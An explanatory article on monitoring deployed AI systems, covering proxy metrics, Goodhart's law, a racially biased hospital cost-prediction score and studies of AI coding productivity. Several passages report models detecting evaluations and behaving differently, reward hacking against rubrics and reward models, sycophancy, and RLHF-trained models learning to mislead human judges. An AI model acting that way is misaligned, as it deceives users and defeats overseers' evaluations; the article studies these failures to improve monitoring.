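# How to tell when a deployed AI system has gone off course

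## What does it mean for an AI project to go off course?

Post-deployment monitoring means measuring an AI system after people have begun to use it. Developers and the organisations that buy from them need it because a system can do well on the measures its makers chose and still produce results that nobody wanted. To find such a failure, they have to decide what to measure, in whom and for how long.

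Suppose a city council opens a chat service for tenants with money troubles, built on a language model (a program that generates text in reply to text). Tenants ask about unpaid rent, benefit claims and letters from their landlords, and can rate each conversation with a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Every month the developer retunes the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up. Between January and December, the share of ratings that are positive rises from 82% to 91%, but the share of users who are behind with their rent three months after a conversation also rises, from 12% to 17%. This may be because tenants rate an answer within a minute of reading it, and "this letter can probably wait" is more pleasant to read than "ring your landlord today".

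The share of positive ratings is the *target metric*, the quantity that the developer builds, tunes or rewards the system to improve. The *purpose* is the result the council wanted when it opened the service, which was for tenants to have their affairs in better order. That is hard to measure, so the developer used the ratings as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Rent arrears are a better proxy, though they miss the tenant who paid the rent by skipping meals. An AI project has gone *off course* when its results depart from the purpose or damage something else that matters, whether or not the target metric shows it.

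To judge whether its service has gone off course, the council needs to know the *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened to the same tenants without the service, or with a different version of it. Nobody can observe that directly. January's 12% is the *baseline*, the level with which the council compares later results, and the service looks harmful against it. But suppose rents rose sharply that summer, and arrears among similar tenants who never used the service went from 12% to 19%. If those tenants are a fair guide to the counterfactual, the service kept about two tenants in every hundred from falling behind. However, tenants who seek advice may differ from those who don't, and then the gap between the two groups would be weak evidence of the service's effect.

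*Ground truth* is the outcome that shows whether a system's output was right. For the advice that a letter could wait, the ground truth becomes known months later, when the landlord goes to court or doesn't. If the tenant moves away, it may never be known.

### Widening the frame of reference

Judging the service by its ratings, against the January baseline and against non-users led to three different conclusions. Each conclusion depends on a different *frame of reference*, meaning the outcomes, people, period and comparison used to judge the results. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper calling for a new way of evaluating AI, defines measurement as assigning a number or category to something, and evaluation as interpreting that measurement in its context. The 91% is a measurement, and whether it is good news depends on the frame. The paper criticizes AI testing for mostly staying within a computational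 frame.

The council can broaden its evaluation in four ways. It can measure more outcomes, such as arrears and missed court dates. It can cover more people, including the users who don't rate their conversations, who are perhaps nineteen in twenty. This also means checking groups separately, because an average can hide that some users, such as tenants with poor English, do worse while the rest do better. It can watch for longer, since users rate a conversation within a minute but an eviction can take most of a year. Or it can change the comparison, as in the case above, where doing so turned an apparent harm into a possible benefit.

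Tracking more outcomes, however, makes false alarms more likely. Suppose the council tracks twenty independent outcomes, none of which the service affects, and raises an alarm whenever one of them gets worse by an amount that chance alone would produce 5% of the time. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The sensible protection is to write down beforehand which outcomes matter and how large a change would count, and to treat anything else that gets worse as a lead to investigate.

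### Four failures that need different detectors

"Off course" covers at least four kinds of failure. This division is not standard, but it is useful because a method that detects one kind can easily miss the others.

The most familiar way to go off course is for *performance to get worse*. For example, benefit rules change in April, and the service keeps quoting last year's thresholds. Engineers use the term *drift* for a change over time in a system's inputs or in how those inputs relate to the right answer. Ratings may not fall, because most tenants can't tell that a threshold is out of date. To catch the problem, the council needs a record of how often the answers were correct at the start and a way to check how often they are correct now. Organisations often lack both. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners asked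 whether anyone had established a performance baseline. It also cites work on digital health in which the ground truth comes late, costs a lot or never comes.

In the original story, the system meets the wrong target well, so nothing has got worse in that sense. Its ratings improve steadily from month to month, and a check on whether the model still behaves as its developer tuned it would find no problem. The developer can detect the gap between the target and the purpose by using a second measure that is closer to the purpose and kept out of the tuning.

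Suppose the developer had tuned the model on arrears instead, and arrears fell. Tenants might be paying the rent first, as the service urged, and leaving the heating bill unpaid. The service would then be achieving what the council asked of it while *damaging an outcome that nobody was measuring*. If somebody can foresee the harm, the developer can add a *guardrail metric*, an outcome such as heating debt that the developer doesn't optimise but monitors to make sure it doesn't get worse. The council has to rely on a tenant complaining, or an adviser at the housing office noticing something odd, to discover harms that nobody foresaw.

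Finally, *harmless single uses can add up to a harmful total*. The service tells each eligible tenant to apply to the city's hardship fund, and each time the answer is correct. Ten thousand tenants apply in the same month, the fund runs out of money, and people in the worst trouble get nothing. An auditor could read every transcript without finding a fault, because the evidence comes from comparing the number of applications with the money left. Rao and colleagues report that researchers who work on incident databases have asked how an incident report can capture a harm that affects thousands of people and may be unobservable in any one of them.

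Effects can also accumulate within one person's life. In *CIRCLE*, a framework for evaluating AI in everyday use, Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2026) give the example of psychological effects associated with over-reliance on chatbots, which they attribute to patterns of interaction over time. A reviewer who samples single answers could not see these patterns.

### Why tests before release cannot settle the matter

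Developers already test their models before release. In a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao and colleagues call such tests common and valuable, but give several reasons why they fall short.

Because a model's output is partly random, the same input can produce different answers, and a correct answer on Monday doesn't guarantee a correct one on Tuesday. Trials can also miss rare failures. If the tenants' service gives dangerous advice once in 2,000 conversations, a trial of 500 conversations has a 78% chance of finding none. At 40,000 conversations a month, the live service would give dangerous advice about twenty times.

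Another reason is that real users bring situations and phrasings that testers, working in controlled settings, did not think of. Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions developers use to compare models, also do not test a model together with the servers, filters, other software and work routines that surround it in use. Researchers have also found models that can detect when they are being evaluated, so those models may behave differently in a test than in use. Rao and colleagues list problems that came to light after release despite testing, including invented facts, security exploits and sycophancy (telling users what they already believe).

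These reasons best explain why a model might perform worse in use than in the laboratory. The other three failures can't be measured before launch for a simpler reason: the outcomes haven't happened yet. The day before launch, no tenant has ignored a letter on the service's advice, and nobody has applied to the fund. A tester can only guess at such effects and simulate some of them.

Evaluators acknowledge that their tests have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI systems, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford University, added that results vary more as evaluators move from a model to a whole system, and then to several systems acting together. Testing more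 of the system is therefore not an easy way to make results more reliable. Writing from a legal perspective, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short trials reveal little about how a system performs in the world, who gains and loses, or what effects follow later. They want continuing evaluation with a basis in law. These are all expert judgements, not counts of how often a good test result has preceded a bad deployment.

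### What NIST means by monitoring

NIST's report AI 800-4, published in March 2026, is the closest thing the field has to a common vocabulary. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 250 participants in total, and reviewed 87 papers. Its staff then sorted the workshop comments and the literature into themes. These themes describe what practitioners worry about and are not a survey of what organisations do.

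Rao and colleagues define the post-deployment phase as the period after an AI system enters at least partial operation. They define monitoring as any measurement in that period, potentially continuous, whether tracking, evaluation, data collection or information gathering. This definition is broad enough to include both a one-off field study and an automatic alarm. They divide monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The last column of the table applies them to the tenants' service.

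| Category | Guiding question | What the council might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of answers that match the current benefit rules |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages and response times |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether tenants understand an answer and check it before acting |
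| Security | Is the system secure against attack and misuse? | Attempts to extract other tenants' details |
| Compliance | Does the system keep to the relevant rules? | Whether the handling of records follows privacy law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | How often the service steers tenants towards the same fund |

To keep the task tractable, Rao and colleagues consider only measurements of an AI system and the components that interact directly with it, which is a narrower scope than the definition suggests. They exclude societal indicators, broader economic trends and the spread of AI models. Their sixth category, large-scale impacts, is just about consistent with this scope because it covers *properties of the system* that have wide downstream impacts. The service's practice of sending everyone to one fund would be included. The fund's balance and the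 city's eviction rate would show whether harm had occurred, but they would probably be excluded.

A second gap is that none of the six categories directly addresses whether a system's target was the right one, although the human factors and large-scale categories leave room for that question. The functionality question covers only whether a system works as intended. A service that earns more positive ratings every month is working as its developer intended, even if ratings were the wrong target. Rao and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem by listing the lack of metrics for benefits to people among the field's open gaps.

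### FRAME, a proposal for evidence from use

The Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), a coalition of researchers and practitioners based at Virginia State University, starts with the people who must decide whether to use a system. Its members distinguish three layers of evidence. *Abstract* knowledge concerns what a model can do in principle and comes from controlled tests. It carries over easily to other settings but leaves out the circumstances of use. *Contextual* knowledge is detailed insight into one setting, such as what a housing office's staff have learned about their tenants, and is hard to compare with anything else. The forum wants to add *systematic* knowledge, which evaluators can compare across sites and which still reflects local conditions.

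Schwartz and colleagues describe how an evaluator might produce it, using the example of an imagined school that adopts a chatbot. Teachers and parents first say what worries them, which is that staff and pupils will defer to the machine. The evaluators define this concern as over-reliance and measure it by counting how often a teacher checks a quiz written by the chatbot against what the pupils are supposed to learn. They run trials with a varied group that includes people who don't use AI, and they can give those people's answers more weight so that enthusiasts don't dominate. They then keep monitoring at the level of the pupil, classroom, school and district. These evaluators start with the concern and derive the metric from it, whereas the developer of the tenants' service started with button presses, which were easy to count.

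The main instrument planned for FRAME is a "testing sandbox", in which large remote panels work through realistic tasks with an AI system and report what they did with its output. That should reveal workarounds and misplaced trust that a benchmark misses. But a panellist given a scenario about rent does not lose a home if the advice is bad, so the sandbox can reproduce only part of what happens in real use. Cost is another difficulty, and Schwartz and colleagues concede that sustained work of this kind may be beyond many individual teams.

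All of this is still a design. The *CIRCLE* paper, published in September 2026, contains no trial data. The forum's web page, Virginia State University's *FRAME*, describes the sandbox and an accompanying "metrics hub" but lists no completed trial, and the forum appears to have published no results elsewhere.

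## How can a system meet its targets and still fail its purpose?

The tenants' service is imaginary, but American hospitals have used a real system with the same fault. It scored patients to help hospitals decide who should get extra care, and it accurately predicted what its makers had built it to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) found in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* that it still underestimated the needs of Black patients. Outside auditors can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but these researchers had its inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' medical records.

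### A health score that predicted cost

Many hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so the hospital in the study used a risk score to help allocate them. It automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile and asked patients' own doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medicines and bills but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the following year. Cost was the target metric, and the purpose was to find the patients who most needed help. Cost was a reasonable proxy because sicker people usually cost more to treat, hospitals run these programmes partly to save money, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms of this kind by how well they predicted cost.

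The scores looked both accurate and fair when measured against cost. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 on average and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared predicted with actual costs for each race would have found little wrong. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* likewise notes that under conventional validity tests, cost would have counted as a reliable measure and the model would have passed.

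Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with illness. They counted the active chronic conditions, such as diabetes or heart failure, in the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. Among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Blood tests and blood-pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

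The reason is that equally ill patients don't always receive the same amount of care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year. The researchers suggest several causes, including transport, competing demands from work and childcare, distrust of the health system and the way doctors treat Black patients. Whatever the causes, even an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate how ill these patients were.

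The researchers simulated how this affected places in the programme. They replaced healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors, who had the final say for many patients, corrected little of this disparity. The patients who enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each band of scores.

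The researchers also trained three new versions of the algorithm in the same way, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients each version placed in its top 3%.

| Quantity predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
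| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each version did best on its own target, but none did badly on the others. The choice of target affected who was in the group much more than it affected accuracy. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy could have picked any of the three without knowing that the choice could nearly double the number of Black patients in the group.

When the researchers told the manufacturer about their findings, it repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut that excess by 84%, to 7,758. This result comes from existing records, and the paper contains no evidence that any patient had yet received better care. The researchers and the manufacturer hoped to build the improvement into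 a future version.

### Repeating the audit elsewhere

Other organisations can use the same method, which has four steps.

1. Choose an outcome that is close to the purpose and that the system was not built to predict.
2. Plot that outcome against the score. If it hardly changes as the score rises, the target is a poor proxy for everyone.
3. Compare groups of people who have the same score. A gap means that a given score stands for different levels of need in different groups.
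4. Train another version on a different target, keeping the data and method the same, and see who moves up or down.

The words "who have the same score" in the third step are easy to skip, but leaving them out can give a badly misleading result. In the hospital's data, the average Black patient was at the 52nd percentile of risk and the average white patient at the 50th. Those figures alone seem to show the algorithm slightly favouring Black patients, but Black patients had 1.9 active conditions on average and white patients 1.2, so Black patients' scores should have been higher still.

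The council could repeat the first three steps using ratings instead of scores. It would check whether, among tenants who gave a thumbs-up, those with poor English are more often behind with their rent three months later. If they are, a thumbs-up from them is weaker evidence.

An auditor needs each person's score, a later outcome, and a record of the person's group. The fourth step also requires the inputs. The auditor needs data on many people because the comparison uses only those with similar scores. The hospital's data covered about 100,000 patient-years, but only about 530 of those in the top 3% of scores came from Black patients.

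Some of this data is often missing. The vendor may refuse to share its scores, or the organisation may not record race or language. Sometimes the outcome exists only for people the system selected. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it makes the loan, so it can't check whether the people it turned down would have repaid. The system may also change the outcome the auditor wants to use. If the care programme had quickly made its patients healthier, high scorers would have looked less ill than they were when the hospital chose them. Obermeyer and colleagues ran several checks to rule out a large effect of this kind.

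Before building anything, a developer can at least ask whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* includes this question.

### Goodhart's law

Cost was a poor proxy for illness even before anyone tried to raise or lower it. Other proxies start out good and get worse because people optimise them. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when used for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. They often occur together, but detecting them requires different measurements.

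*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise. Height helps in basketball, but *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that a random seven-footer would probably not be as good as the best player, who is shorter. Anyone who selects for height also selects for the difference between height and skill. Suppose that a proxy equals the purpose plus independent noise, and that the purpose and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Then a case that scores 4 points above average on the proxy will, on average, be only 2 points above average on the purpose. An evaluator can expose this shortfall by measuring the purpose directly in the selected cases and comparing the results with the proxy scores.

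With noise of this kind, selecting harder still does some good, but that isn't true of every kind of error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the result depends on how often the error takes extreme values. If very large errors are common enough, optimizing the proxy further can become useless or even harmful.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimisation pushes the proxy to values at which its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Height is a good sign of basketball ability among ordinary players, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches (2.72 metres), needed leg braces to walk. An average over all cases can hide this kind of failure, so evaluators should check the highest-scoring cases separately, and check again as scores rise.

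*Causal Goodhart* happens when somebody changes the proxy without advancing the purpose it stands for, as when a teacher raises pupils' grades without teaching them anything. A different exam, marked by somebody else, would show this if those pupils did no better than before.

In *adversarial Goodhart*, other people have their own reasons to affect the measure. In the usual story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The authorities were counting dead snakes when they wanted fewer live ones. Counting live cobras in randomly chosen places would have exposed the scheme, especially if the breeders couldn't influence the count.

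The tenants' service could fail in the extremal way. Suppose the council had also looked at its figures between January and December, and that rents and the mix of tenants stayed the same. These numbers are invented.

| Month | Reassuring sentences per answer | Positive ratings | Behind with rent three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 82% | 12% |
| March | 2 | 85% | 10% |
| June | 3 | 87% | 10% |
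| September | 5 | 89% | 13% |
| December | 8 | 91% | 17% |

A little reassurance helps at first, because it gets frightened tenants to open their letters and ring the landlord. More reassurance persuades them that they can wait. If the developer had checked the proxy in March, it would have found ratings rising and arrears falling, and might reasonably have concluded that ratings were safe to optimise. By December the same check would have pointed to the opposite conclusion. A proxy that passed a test before tuning therefore needs testing again afterwards. OpenAI faced a real case of this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering.

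### What happens when developers optimise a language model's reward

Researchers have measured the same pattern in language models. Developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers a person would prefer, then tune the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied how far this can go before the answers get worse. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at every stage, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers, optimised against the proxies, and then scored the results with the gold model.

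The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. One of their methods was best-of-*n*, which means generating *n* answers and keeping the one that the proxy scores highest. For this method the gold score fitted a simple formula:

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

*R* is the improvement in the gold score, and *d* measures how far the selected answers have moved from the ones the original model would give. *α* sets how quickly quality improves at first, and *β* sets how quickly the losses build up. Quality peaks when *d* reaches *α*/(2*β*), and at twice that distance all the improvement is gone. The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for *n* up to 1,000, and it predicted the new results well when they tested it with *n* up to 60,000.

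Larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall in quality mainly to extremal Goodhart, since simple noise would have slowed the rise without reversing it. But the experiment used GPT-3-era models. Its labels also came from a gold model instead of people, so it could not capture any difference between what those labels rewarded and what people want.

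*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeats the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and examines how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. It finds that the attainable improvement grows roughly with √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and *K* is a limit on how far the tuned model may move from the original. Raising *K* helps until it reaches about log *M*. After that, more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes, and the developer needs more data. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum attainable improvement by only about 41%, all else equal.

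A bad proxy can affect quality in ways other than a rise followed by a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a proxy whose scores are always too high by the same amount. It still ranks every answer correctly, so choosing the top-ranked answer does no harm. In other conditions, quality can decline immediately, or decline and then recover. An evaluator who waits for quality to peak could miss a system that was getting worse from the start.

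A score can also rise without any improvement in quality. In an experiment by Wahi (2026), described in the same paper, a change to a prompt raised the measured alignment of a system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system had copied the expected vocabulary, but its precision at identifying defects had not improved.

Many developers now use a *rubric*, a list of criteria that another model uses to score answers. Researchers at Scale AI tested this approach on medical and scientific questions in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). When the scoring model was weak, training produced large gains that stronger scoring models did not confirm. Stronger scoring models reduced the problem but did not remove it, and they could not help when the rubric left out something important. In those cases, a developer who relied on the rubric would have released the trained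 system, even though models that judged the answers without the rubric preferred the system as it was before training.

A second measure can also confirm a gain. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), researchers trained a system with a rubric, then had two models from other families judge its answers without a rubric. The average quality score still rose, though only slightly, from 0.743 to 0.755 in one comparison.

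Unlike these experiments, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) used people as the final judges, and its results suggest that human approval has the same weakness as a reward model. The paper compared training on an imperfect reward with training on whether answers were correct. Rewarding correctness made answers more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or even fell. Training on the imperfect reward raised approval much more, but people also accepted more wrong answers, because the model had learned to persuade them even when it was wrong.

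### The second outcome is a proxy too

A sceptic could say that this kind of audit only swaps one flawed measure for another. In the hospital study, the count of chronic conditions came from medical records. People who can't get to a doctor have fewer recorded diagnoses as well as lower bills, so the records partly measure how much care people use. The bias checklist describes a stroke-prediction model in which colon cancer screening and sinusitis appeared to be risk factors, because they identified patients who used a lot of health care.

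The programme exists to help the patients who would benefit most, and hospitals assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Even a perfect measure of illness would therefore have been only a proxy for benefit, which Obermeyer and colleagues did not measure.

This objection is partly correct. No second outcome settles the matter, but one can still be a useful check if its errors differ from those of the target metric. In the earlier example, selected cases score 4 points above average on the target metric, of which 2 points are real and 2 are error. A second measure with unrelated errors will show the correct gain of 2 points on average, however noisy it is in any single case. If half of the error is common to both measures, the second will show a gain of 3 points and overstate the real improvement by half. If all of the error is common to both, the second will show the same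 4-point gain as the first and be useless as a check.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that combining several reward models reduced over-optimisation. It worked better when the models had differed since the earliest stage of training than when they differed only in the final stage. But some failures remained because every model in the group made similar mistakes. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports that a group of evaluators gave a system rising scores while its accuracy on school mathematics problems fell.

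Two judges can disagree often and still both overrate long, confident answers. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that disagreement reveals only the errors particular to each judge. The rubric study with two outside judges cites a stable disagreement rate of about 12% as proof that the judges are independent, but that rate would not reveal errors they share. It is better evidence of independence if the measures get their information in different ways.

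The hospital audit does well by this standard because a blood test reading does not depend on what an insurer paid, although the test can be wrong and the hospital has results only for patients who were tested. Diagnoses and bills do share some errors, but these probably hid part of the gap between Black and white patients, because missing diagnoses make people who get less care look healthier than they are. The true gap may therefore be larger than the one in the study.

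For the tenants' service, the council could combine landlords' reports of arrears, court records of eviction cases, and phone calls asking a random sample of users whether they skipped meals to pay the rent. If all three show tenants doing worse while ratings improve, a fault in any one source is unlikely to be the explanation. The developer should leave at least one of the three out when tuning the system.

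## What should the outcomes be compared with?

Suppose the council's sources agree that 17% of tenants are behind with their rent three months after using the service. To tell whether the service is doing well, the council has to compare that figure with another, and every available comparison can be misleading.

The easiest comparison is with the *system's own past*, as long as somebody recorded a baseline. But it won't show a fault that was there from the start. A health-risk score that underestimates Black patients' needs by the same amount every year would look steady. Organisations also tend to bring in a new system when things are unusually bad, so their figures might have improved without it.

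*Test results* help the council check whether the service works as well in use as it did before release. If 95% of its answers were correct in testing and 88% are correct now, the service may have got worse, or real tenants may ask harder questions than those in the test. Tests also don't measure most of what happens after a tenant gets an answer, including arrears.

Another option is *the human practice that the system replaced*. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose this in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), a framework in which outside assessors ask whether AI brings a net benefit over the status quo. Suppose only 11% of tenants who saw a housing adviser fell behind with their rent. That is a better result than the service's, but the advisers may have seen only 500 tenants a month, and only those who could take a morning off work. They may also have done useful things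 that nobody recorded, such as noticing that a tenant was ill. If the council has already dismissed the advisers, it can't collect better figures.

Comparing the service with *having no system* is the most direct way to test whether it does any good. This is difficult because a system's own actions can hide what would have happened otherwise. For example, nobody learns how users would have responded to articles that a recommender system didn't show them. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem from focus groups with 37 practitioners at six organisations. Teams in four of the seven groups tracked outcomes, but some struggled to attribute a change in outcomes to their model, because effects were small and conditions around the model kept changing. Comparing the service with no system can also set too low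 a standard, since a leaflet might help tenants just as much for less money.

The *stated purpose* provides a fixed standard. If the council promised to get arrears below 10%, the service is failing at 17%, even if arrears would have been 19% without it. This standard is useful because a system can beat every alternative and still not be good enough. But purposes are often vague, and an operator can reinterpret a phrase like "in better order" once the results are in.

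Finally, the council can ask for *the later judgement of the people affected*. After six months, tenants can report things that no database records, such as worry or advice they regret taking. But they don't know what would have happened without the service, and those it failed most badly may be the hardest to reach. Suppose 50 of 1,000 users lose their homes. If half of the other users answer a survey but only five of those 50 do, people who lost their homes make up 5% of users but only about 1% of the replies.

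The council should choose its comparison based on the decision it has to make. To find out whether something has broken, it should compare current outcomes with those from the recent past. To decide whether to keep paying for the service, it should compare them with the outcomes it could expect from the best realistic alternative use of the same money, which may be something other than returning to the old practice or doing nothing.

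### How far downstream to measure

The verdict also depends on how far researchers follow a system's effects. In AI-assisted programming, for example, software passes through stages that they can count. Developers write lines of code and save related changes as a *commit*. They then submit a *pull request*, a proposal to add their changes to a shared program, which colleagues usually review before somebody merges it. Eventually the developers publish a *release*, which people may download.

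*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double productivity within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

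That comparison with the company's own past also reflects everything else that changed over the period. So the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. They estimated that, at the level of use reached in April 2026, AI had raised output to 1.46 times what it would have been without AI. A looser analysis that did not adjust for each calendar month separately gave 1.72 times.

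Averaged over all the months since developers adopted AI, the gain was smaller, at 42% in the looser analysis and 22% with the monthly allowances. Two methods that compared adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI gave gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two methods understate an effect that grows with use, but they accept that the size of the gain is less certain than its direction.

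Developers seem unlikely to have simply split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target, because the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. But the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

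The choice of comparison could easily have hidden this fall in human review. AI-written pull requests and others by the same author in the same month were almost equally likely to be reviewed by a human, because human review had become less common across the company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a gap across 224 organisations that also depended on how it was calculated. Human review was typically less common for AI-written pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for much of it.

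Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where people store and share code. They matched each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. Developers from the same week would have been a poor guide to how people work without AI, because many people use these tools without leaving any public trace.

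The table gives their estimates for three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, a supervised agent writes and edits code while the developer watches, and an autonomous agent carries out a whole task alone. The last column combines the three effects.

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | Autonomous agents | Level with all three, compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
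| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not estimated | 1.3 times |

AI's effect on programming looks transformative when measured in lines of code but modest when measured in releases. Developers may also adopt tools when they are about to be busy, which would inflate these estimates. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a non-AI tool for packaging software. Commits rose by 23% in the long run after developers adopted Docker, far less than the 109% for supervised agents.

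Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new human effort. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A* and human effort at the next stage stays the same, output there grows by a factor *G*. With the values that best fit the autocomplete results, the formula is:

*G* = 1 / ∛(0.25 + 0.75/*A*³)

For autocomplete, *A* was 3.28 for lines of code, so the formula predicts 54% more files. The actual estimate was 51%, though the two match partly because the formula was fitted to these data. *G* can't exceed about 1.59, however large *A* becomes, because somebody still has to put the code together and check it. The formula predicted much smaller gains from supervised agents than the researchers found, probably because those agents also help with later stages. The bottleneck may therefore move as the tools improve.

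The number of new iPhone and iPad apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 before early 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the researchers found that total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling in Apple's, Google's and Chrome's stores. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

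The share of code that AI writes would be an even worse measure of benefit. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of Python functions in the United States, but the study's data page estimates that AI raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer and colleagues can show whether the extra software was worth having. At the software company, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise, but this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to how hard the code will be to maintain. Demirer and colleagues infer quality only from ratings and downloads, so they can't tell whether the new apps went unused because they were poor or because people never found them. Their developer estimates come from public projects and so miss most software that businesses write for themselves.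 Neither study assigned AI tools at random, and the company, which set no limit on spending on AI tools, was an unusually favourable case.

Later outcomes are closer to the system's purpose, but they take longer to appear and depend on more things besides the system. An organisation should measure at several stages, so that it can see where a gain disappears.

### Choosing guardrails before launch

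At the software company, human review would have been an obvious guardrail metric. He and colleagues recommend that organisations set targets for how many pull requests people review, and how thoroughly, alongside any output target. They also advise deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review.

An organisation can find candidates for comparison by asking its staff how they would meet the target if they didn't care about the purpose. Someone at the company might have said they would approve everything without reading it. It also helps to ask who has to deal with the extra output and who loses out if the system is wrong. For the tenants' service, those questions might lead the organisation to look at the council's hardship fund and unpaid heating bills.

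Before launch, the organisation should record a baseline for each guardrail and decide how much worsening it will tolerate. It should also write down what it will do if a guardrail crosses that limit, because people who have spent a year on a project can easily find reasons to dismiss a bad result.

The smaller the limit, the more data the organisation needs to check that it has been met. Suppose 10% of tenants have heating debts and the council will tolerate a rise of no more than two percentage points. It compares 500 tenants from before launch with 500 from afterwards and finds no change. This is weak evidence that the guardrail has held, because the 95% margin of error is about 3.7 points either way and the share of tenants in debt could have risen by more than the limit. With 2,000 tenants in each group and the same result, the margin would fall to about 1.9 points and the council could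 reasonably rule out a rise that large.

### The cost of watching more outcomes

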